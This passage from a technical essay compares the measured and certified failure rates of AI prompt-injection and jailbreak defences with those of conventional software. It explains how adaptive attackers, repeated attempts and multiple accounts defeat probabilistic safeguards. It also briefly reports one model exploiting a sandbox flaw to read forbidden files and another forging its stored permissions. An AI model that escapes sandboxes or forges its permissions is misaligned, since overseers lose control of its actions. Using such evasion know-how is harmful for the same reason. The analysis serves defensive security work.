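Progent prevented about five sixths of successful attacks in the LaunchSafe test but less than a tenth here. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of runs on two of the models. Progent blocked eight of the 116 corrupted actions the agents attempted. A fuller version of DRIFT, which also checks actions against a plan, blocked three of 57. Every block came from a check on the values in an action, such as an amount. Checks on which tools the agent could use blocked nothing, because the task needed those tools.

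The enforcement code worked as designed. Its rules amounted to

refund(order, amount) is allowed,

when the user's actual requirement was

refund(order, amount) is allowed only if amount = recorded(order).

As with the Wi-Fi proof, the specification left out the requirement that the attacker went on to violate.

Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting each important value only from a source with the authority to set it. In the refund case, the amount could come from the order record but not from the buyer's message. These rules are easy to specify in their benchmark because each user request names the authorised source. Real requests often don't, so somebody would have to write the missing rules. The rules also wouldn't catch false information from an authorised source. If the user asks only why the buyer wants a refund, for example, the buyer is the right source even if the answer is false.

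CaMeL, which tracks where every value came from, already supports rules of this kind. The researchers configured it to take amounts and recipients only from trusted fields, which explains its low attack success rate. But it completed only 13.3 per cent of tasks even without an attack. Its developers had reported a much smaller drop in completed tasks on AgentDojo, from 84 per cent for an undefended agent to 77 per cent with CaMeL. Many of the Amazon tasks require values that the agent discovers as it works, and a strict rule about sources can block those too. A team might write better rules for its own business than the researchers wrote for a benchmark.

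An agent that does very little gives attackers few opportunities, so it helps to compare successful attacks with tasks completed. For every 100 tasks completed under attack, there were about 20 successful attacks with no defence, 9 with CaMeL and 7 with DRIFT's probabilistic filter. By this measure, CaMeL only about halved the rate of successful attacks, and the filter did slightly better.

That ranking might not hold against an adaptive attacker. With DRIFT's filter in place, 2.4 per cent of attacks that tried to change the agent's goal succeeded, compared with 12.1 per cent of those that made false claims. The filter removed false claims much less often because they look like ordinary business information. An attacker who noticed this would use false claims. CaMeL's rate stayed between 1.0 and 1.5 per cent for every kind of attack because its rules depend on where a value came from, not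 on how persuasive the text is.

### What a probabilistic certificate covers

Researchers can sometimes calculate a limit on a probabilistic safeguard's failure rate instead of only measuring the rate. SmoothLLM was the first jailbreak defence with such a limit. It defends against attacks that add a carefully chosen string of characters to a harmful request. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each one and runs the model on all of them. If at least half the copies fail to jailbreak the model, it returns the response to one of those copies.

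The original certificate assumed that an attack string always stops working once at least *k* of its characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two small models and found that the success rate falls quickly as more characters change but does not reach zero. They therefore assume only that

Pr(jailbreak | at least *k* characters of the string changed) ≤ ε.

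In their worked example, an organisation wants to stop at least 95 per cent of one type of attack on Llama 2 and sets ε at 5 per cent. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Measurements of that attack fit the curve 0.292*e*^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013. It drops below 0.05 when *k* is about 5.5, so the organisation uses *k* = 6.
2. The prompt has 240 characters, of which 100 belong to the attack string, and SmoothLLM changes 24 at random. At least six of the changes fall within the string about 98 per cent of the time.
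3. Each altered copy therefore defeats the attack with a probability of at least 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93.
4. The organisation runs enough copies for the vote to reach its 95 per cent target. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest ten.

The 5 per cent tolerance applies to each altered copy, not to the whole defence. If the copies fail independently, then with ten of them the attack would win the vote only about twice in 100,000 tries, a far lower rate than the organisation asked for. However, no value of *k* would justify a tolerance below 1.3 per cent, because the fitted curve levels off there.

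The mathematics is sound, but the certificate covers only attacks that behave like those tested. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested two attack methods on seven-billion-parameter models, which are very small by current standards. They note that one of the methods is harder to disrupt and would need a larger *k*. They also assume that the attacker cannot see the random changes or adapt to them during the attack.

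Another problem is that the curve shows an average over many attack strings, while the certificate is valid only if the 5 per cent limit holds for the particular string an attacker uses. If one string in 20 survives any random changes and the other 19 always fail, the average success rate is still 5 per cent, but the certificate does not apply to the string that survives, and ten copies protect against it no better than one. An attacker who can test strings in advance will choose that string.

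## Whether the failure rates can be compared

The published figures count very different things, but the third premise of the comparability argument is that one scale can measure the residual risk of both AI safeguards and conventional systems.

| System | Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4's verified code | 0 in more than 15 years | Reported functional correctness defects | Leaks through the processor, and all unproved code |
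| Rust code in Android | 0.2 per million lines | Memory-safety vulnerabilities found | Every other kind of vulnerability |
| The LLVM 2.8 compiler | About 2 in a million | Random test programs it miscompiled | How often real programs go wrong |
| Computers in the FLIPPYRAM study | 11.3% | Computers on which Rowhammer flipped a bit | Whether an attacker could use the flip |
| Intel chips open to Branch Privilege Injection | 5,700 bytes a second | Speed of the leak | How likely anyone is to attack |
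| Twelve AI defences | 71–100% | Attacked cases in which a search found a working message | The cost of the search |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface | 78.6% | Attacked cases that failed within 200 attempts | How many attempts a real attacker would get |
| CaMeL on Amazon's benchmark | 1.3% | Attacks from a fixed list that succeeded | Attacks designed to beat CaMeL |

None of the conventional figures converts directly into a share of successful attacks. But the expected harm per year has the same unit for both kinds of system. For an AI safeguard, it is

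attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

For a flaw in conventional software, it is

chance per year that an attacker finds the flaw before its repair × victims reached before the repair × damage per victim.

A common scale therefore exists in principle, but each figure in the table supplies at most one factor of these products.

Two systems with the same expected harm can also fail in very different patterns. Suppose a document store has 1,000 customers, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that attackers find a flaw and steal files from all of them before it is repaired. An AI assistant also has 1,000 customers, each of whom is attacked once a year, and each attack independently has a 1 per cent chance of success. In both cases, an average of ten customers a year lose files. The store's customers lose nothing in 99 years out of 100, on average, and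 all lose files in the remaining year. Between 4 and 17 of the assistant's customers lose files in almost every year. The assistant's owner will soon know its failure rate, whereas the store's owner may see no failures for decades.

### Repeated attempts

The assistant in this example faces one attack per customer, but a real attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 per cent, that chance is 63 per cent after 100 attempts and 99.3 per cent after 500.

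Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) applies the same formula to conventional software, using the example of a program that handles ten inputs a second, as a flight controller might. The program handles 360,000 inputs in ten hours. To have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in that time, it must fail on fewer than about 3 inputs in 10¹⁵. A controller that failed on 1 per cent of its inputs would fail after about ten seconds.

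Attacks on AI models do not follow the formula closely, because some targets are much weaker than others. In July 2026, Anthropic published tests in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, 0.56 per cent of attempts succeeded. Independent attempts at that rate would have broken about 27 scenarios, but the attacker broke 13. In 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 0.54 per cent of attempts succeeded. The formula predicts about nine broken scenarios, but the attacker broke only one. All of the roughly 15 successes were in that scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked.

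A simple case shows why this happens. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success against half of the targets and no chance against the other half, the average success rate is 1 per cent. After 500 attempts on each target, an attacker will almost certainly have broken every weak target and no strong one. The share of broken targets is then 50 per cent, whereas it would be 99.3 per cent if every target had the average success rate.

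A short test may not show the difference between the measured success rate and the rate expected if attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a 33.6 per cent success rate within ten attempts against Claude Opus 4.5. This was close to the 38 per cent that independence would predict, and the gap appeared only in the longer test. Dependence can also help the attacker, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt.

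A company cannot tell from the average whether its assistant is a weak target. If the assistant resembles the one computer-use scenario that failed, each attempt has about a 7.5 per cent chance of success, and at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

### Finding, reusing and repairing an attack

A deterministic flaw may take years to find, but once an attacker finds it, the attack works every time until somebody repairs the flaw. An attacker can usually search in private, on a purchased copy of the product, so failed attempts use up only time and equipment.

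Attacking a hosted AI model means sending messages to a company that may be watching. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely, and that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking. Detection can matter a great deal. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure leads the company to block the attacker with probability *d*, the chance of succeeding before being blocked is

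*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding (*p*) and a 5 per cent chance of getting the account blocked (*d*), an attacker with one account has about a 17 per cent chance of succeeding before being blocked. With six accounts, the chance rises to about 67 per cent. An attacker who is never blocked will eventually succeed.

Attackers can also practise on a different model, including one they have downloaded, and then use the messages that worked against the target. Gray Swan and its partners built a benchmark from 1,130 attacks that transferred well between models. A single attack from this set succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol, so practising on one model may help much more against some targets than others.

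A company that hosts its own model can search usage records later. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic reviewed recent usage after a researcher reported a jailbreak of Fable 5, and said it had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. Companies whose software runs on customers' own computers usually cannot do this. However, reviewers find only what they recognise, and Anthropic was judging its own product.

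A working attack can spread in both kinds of system. A software exploit may work on every unpatched copy of a program, and Anthropic warns that a single malicious text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. The AI attack may be less reliable, since agents have different tasks and may respond differently. But millions of people may use the same model, so even a low success rate could produce many victims.

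AI systems and conventional software differ in how quickly and completely they can be repaired. The provider of a hosted model can update it for every customer at once, while conventional software often stays vulnerable until each owner installs a patch. But a correct patch removes the flaw, whereas changes to an AI system usually only make attacks less likely to succeed. When Anthropic added detectors that inspect incoming material, the number of coding scenarios the attacker could break in Opus 5 fell from 13 to 4.

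A later update may also undo a repair. In Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, Nancy Wang of the security company 1Password recommends that any change to a model or its instructions automatically trigger a set of test attacks. Developers of conventional software run similar tests after each change. A deterministic program that passes such a test will keep passing it unless something else changes, but an attack on a model that varies its answers may fail in the test and succeed the next day.

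### Known flaws that attackers ignore

Attackers do not exploit most known software flaws. In 2021 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to repair flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. It said these made up less than 4 per cent of all known flaws.

The 4 per cent figure is an estimate of the share of known flaws that attackers have used anywhere, not a company's chance of harm. If a company's software contained 1,000 typical known flaws, attackers somewhere might have used up to 40 of them, and one could be enough to break in. The figure also omits unnoticed attacks, which matters for flaws such as Spectre that leave few traces.

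Comparing this figure with the 71 to 100 per cent success rates against twelve AI defences would be misleading. CISA's figure reflects what criminals chose to do, while the AI rates come from skilled researchers trying to break the defences. Researchers can write working exploits for many software flaws that criminals ignore. A fair comparison would need either the share of known jailbreaks and prompt injections that criminals have used, or the share of software defences that researchers with a comparable budget can break.

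Criminals may ignore a flaw because an easier one is available or because an exploit would take too long to write. The low share of flaws that are exploited therefore depends partly on how long exploits take to write, and AI models are shortening that time.

### AI models that search for bugs

Claude found hundreds of bugs that earlier fuzzing had missed in open-source libraries, and AI-assisted searches found several soundness bugs in Lean within weeks. AI can also speed up the exploitation of bugs. According to a SecurityWeek headline, Claude Mythos rapidly created exploits for "N-days", which are publicly known flaws that many owners have not yet patched. An outside tester also saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its own sandbox to read files it was not meant to reach, which Anthropic rated as low severity.

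Whether faster searching helps attackers depends on who finds a flaw first and how long repairs take. Suppose attackers find a particular flaw at a rate of 2 per cent a year and defenders at 8 per cent. On average, somebody finds it after ten years, and there is a 20 per cent chance that attackers find it first. If AI makes both sides 100 times as fast, that chance stays the same, but the average time falls to about five weeks.

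Suppose defenders need 30 days to repair a flaw they have found. The chance that attackers independently find it in that time is only about 0.2 per cent at the old speed, but 15 per cent at the new speed. This raises the total chance that attackers get to use the flaw from about 20 per cent to 32 per cent. If AI also cuts the repair time to three days, the total falls to about 21 per cent.

Conventional systems could thus become more dangerous for a time and then safer, as defenders remove flaws that might otherwise have survived for decades. Old software that nobody maintains would only become more dangerous. These changes in risk also make conventional systems an unstable benchmark. An AI safeguard that matches their risk during the dangerous period may be too weak a few years later, when they have become safer.

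### What a test without failures shows

Developers often respond to a known failure rate by improving the system until it passes every test. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be 1 per cent. To support a claim of one failure in a million trials, a developer would need about three million successes in a row.

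Testing therefore cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. Demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

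Fixing bugs during the test does not solve the problem, because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment with six programs and estimated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only a 50 per cent chance of running for another 1,000. More confidence requires other evidence, such as a proof or a record of similar systems. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheaper computers have made very long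 simulated tests possible. The limit may then be whether the test can detect a wrong answer.

The 3/*n* rule also requires trials that represent real use, which is a particular problem for security. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Such a fault hardly matters if inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker who learns the right input can trigger it immediately.

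If lean-zip's 105.8 million fuzzing runs had been independent random trials, they would put an upper limit of about 3 in 100 million on the rate of memory errors in its own code for such inputs. They would not limit the success rate of an attacker who already knows an input that triggers such an error.

AI tests have the same weakness. As Baig and colleagues put it, passing *n* trials "bounds a rate and not a possibility". Opus 5 resisted attacks in all 129 browser scenarios, but a new kind of attack might succeed much more often, and adding thousands of similar scenarios would not rule that out.

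Developers of both kinds of system therefore try to reach low failure rates by combining layers. If two layers each fail on one input in 1,000 and fail independently, both will fail on only one in a million. Butler and Finelli warn that independence is hard to justify. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, each of which ran on a million inputs. Different versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

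This casts doubt on similar claims about AI safeguards. Anthropic combines detectors that examine incoming material with a classifier that examines the agent's outgoing actions, and says the two layers fail independently. Checking at different points should help, but an injected request that looks ordinary might get past both, as the requests to compare hotels got past Opus 5.

### A second channel that may be perfect

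Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying is justified. Their work grew out of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software. Its designers were not expected to make it perfect, but it could fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

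Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call the complicated system channel A and the simple one channel B. A channel is "perfect" if it will never fail in a way that matters, however long it runs. Let *p*_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly selected demand, and *p*_B the probability that B is not perfect. They assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Then

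P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = *p*_A × *p*_B.

The last step does not require A and B to fail independently. Whether B has a fault was settled before the demand arrived, so for known values of *p*_A and *p*_B, a failure of A on one demand gives no information about whether B is perfect.

In their example, A fails on one demand in 1,000 and assessors think there is a 1 per cent chance that B is imperfect. The product is 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby then add another 1 in 100,000 for causes that could defeat both channels, such as a mistake in the safety requirements:

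10⁻⁵ + (10⁻³ × 10⁻²) = 2 × 10⁻⁵.

The allowance for common causes accounts for half the total. In 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Neither met the system's definition of failure, although the one in control could not send commands to the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby describe this as essentially a common-cause failure, because the same mistaken definition of a healthy computer disabled both the controls and the warning.

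An AI agent and a permission check can form a similar pair. Suppose the agent follows 2 per cent of injected instructions, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the check has a flaw. The chance that a randomly selected attack succeeds is then at most 0.02 × 0.01, or 1 in 5,000.

The advantage is much greater over many attempts. If two trained detectors miss 2 per cent and 1 per cent of attacks, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has an 86 per cent chance of getting past both at least once, even if the detectors fail independently. With the possibly perfect check, the chance is at most 1 per cent, because the attacker can succeed only if the check has a flaw, however many attempts they make.

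The clearest reason not to put a proved component and a probabilistic safeguard on the same scale is that their failure rates measure different things. A 1 per cent failure rate means that 1 per cent of attacks succeed against a probabilistic safeguard such as a detector, but for a proved component it means a 1 per cent chance that any successful attack is possible.

### Where an attacker breaks the assumptions

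The formula applies to randomly selected demands, but an attacker selects them deliberately. An attacker who keeps trying can push the model's failure probability towards 1, so that *p*_A × *p*_B approaches *p*_B. The model's resistance may still slow the attacker and give the company time to respond, but the long-run guarantee depends entirely on the check.

An attacker may also use one channel to damage the other. An AI agent might try this, as Gemini did when it forged its stored permissions in Baig and colleagues' experiment, whereas a faulty shutdown program at Sizewell B would not try to rewire the secondary system. Mythos 5.1's use of the sandbox flaw is another warning, since the sandbox is supposed to hold even when the model misbehaves. In such cases a company should treat the possibility as a common cause of failure and add its probability to the total, not multiply it by a small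 number.

Estimating *p*_B is also hard. A check with a valid proof can still be imperfect, because the specification may leave out the event that matters. Littlewood and Rushby had no experience of such estimates to draw on and chose 1 per cent as a cautious figure. Amazon's six specification errors in 169 proofs suggest that this may be too low, although a simple safety check should be easier to specify than a whole library. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

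Later researchers have tried to make weaker evidence usable. In *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues discuss how assessors could use the probability that a single system is perfect to judge whether it will run for its whole lifetime without failing. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, the same researchers consider a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect". Neither approach removes the problem of an opponent who looks for the remaining fault.

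Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested four deterministic checks against 33 attack variants that would have done harm. A simple list of permitted tools let 27 through, a basic check of each action's details let 18 through, and a more careful version let 6 through. The strictest check, which limited the agent to what the user's task required, let one through.

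They also ran two small open models behind the strictest check, with 156 attacks on each. The models attempted the attacker's action in 64 and 84 per cent of cases, and the check let through 1.3 and 7.7 per cent of the attacks. Marked text combined with a trained detector let through 12 per cent on the smaller model but none on the larger, where it did better than the strict check. However, the attacks did not adapt to the defence. In a simulation with a persistent attacker, the trained defences always failed eventually. But the simulation assumed that they weaken with repeated attempts, and the larger model's results did not fit that assumption.

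With the strictest check in place, a simulated attacker with complete control of the model still succeeded in some unauthorised action in 23 per cent of cases. None of these actions was classed as severe, such as changing the settings of industrial equipment. The successful attacks used permitted actions, for instance by writing false statements in a report the user had asked for. The check might therefore be perfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense if only severe actions count as failures, but not if false reports do. Aljumaily and colleagues scored severity by the tool used, so a false report got the same low score even if someone might rely on it to run a factory.

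The number of users changes the meaning of *p*_B as well. If 1,000 companies install the same permission check and it has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the expected number of exposed companies is ten. But because the companies share one piece of code, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of them is exposed and a 1 per cent chance that all of them are.
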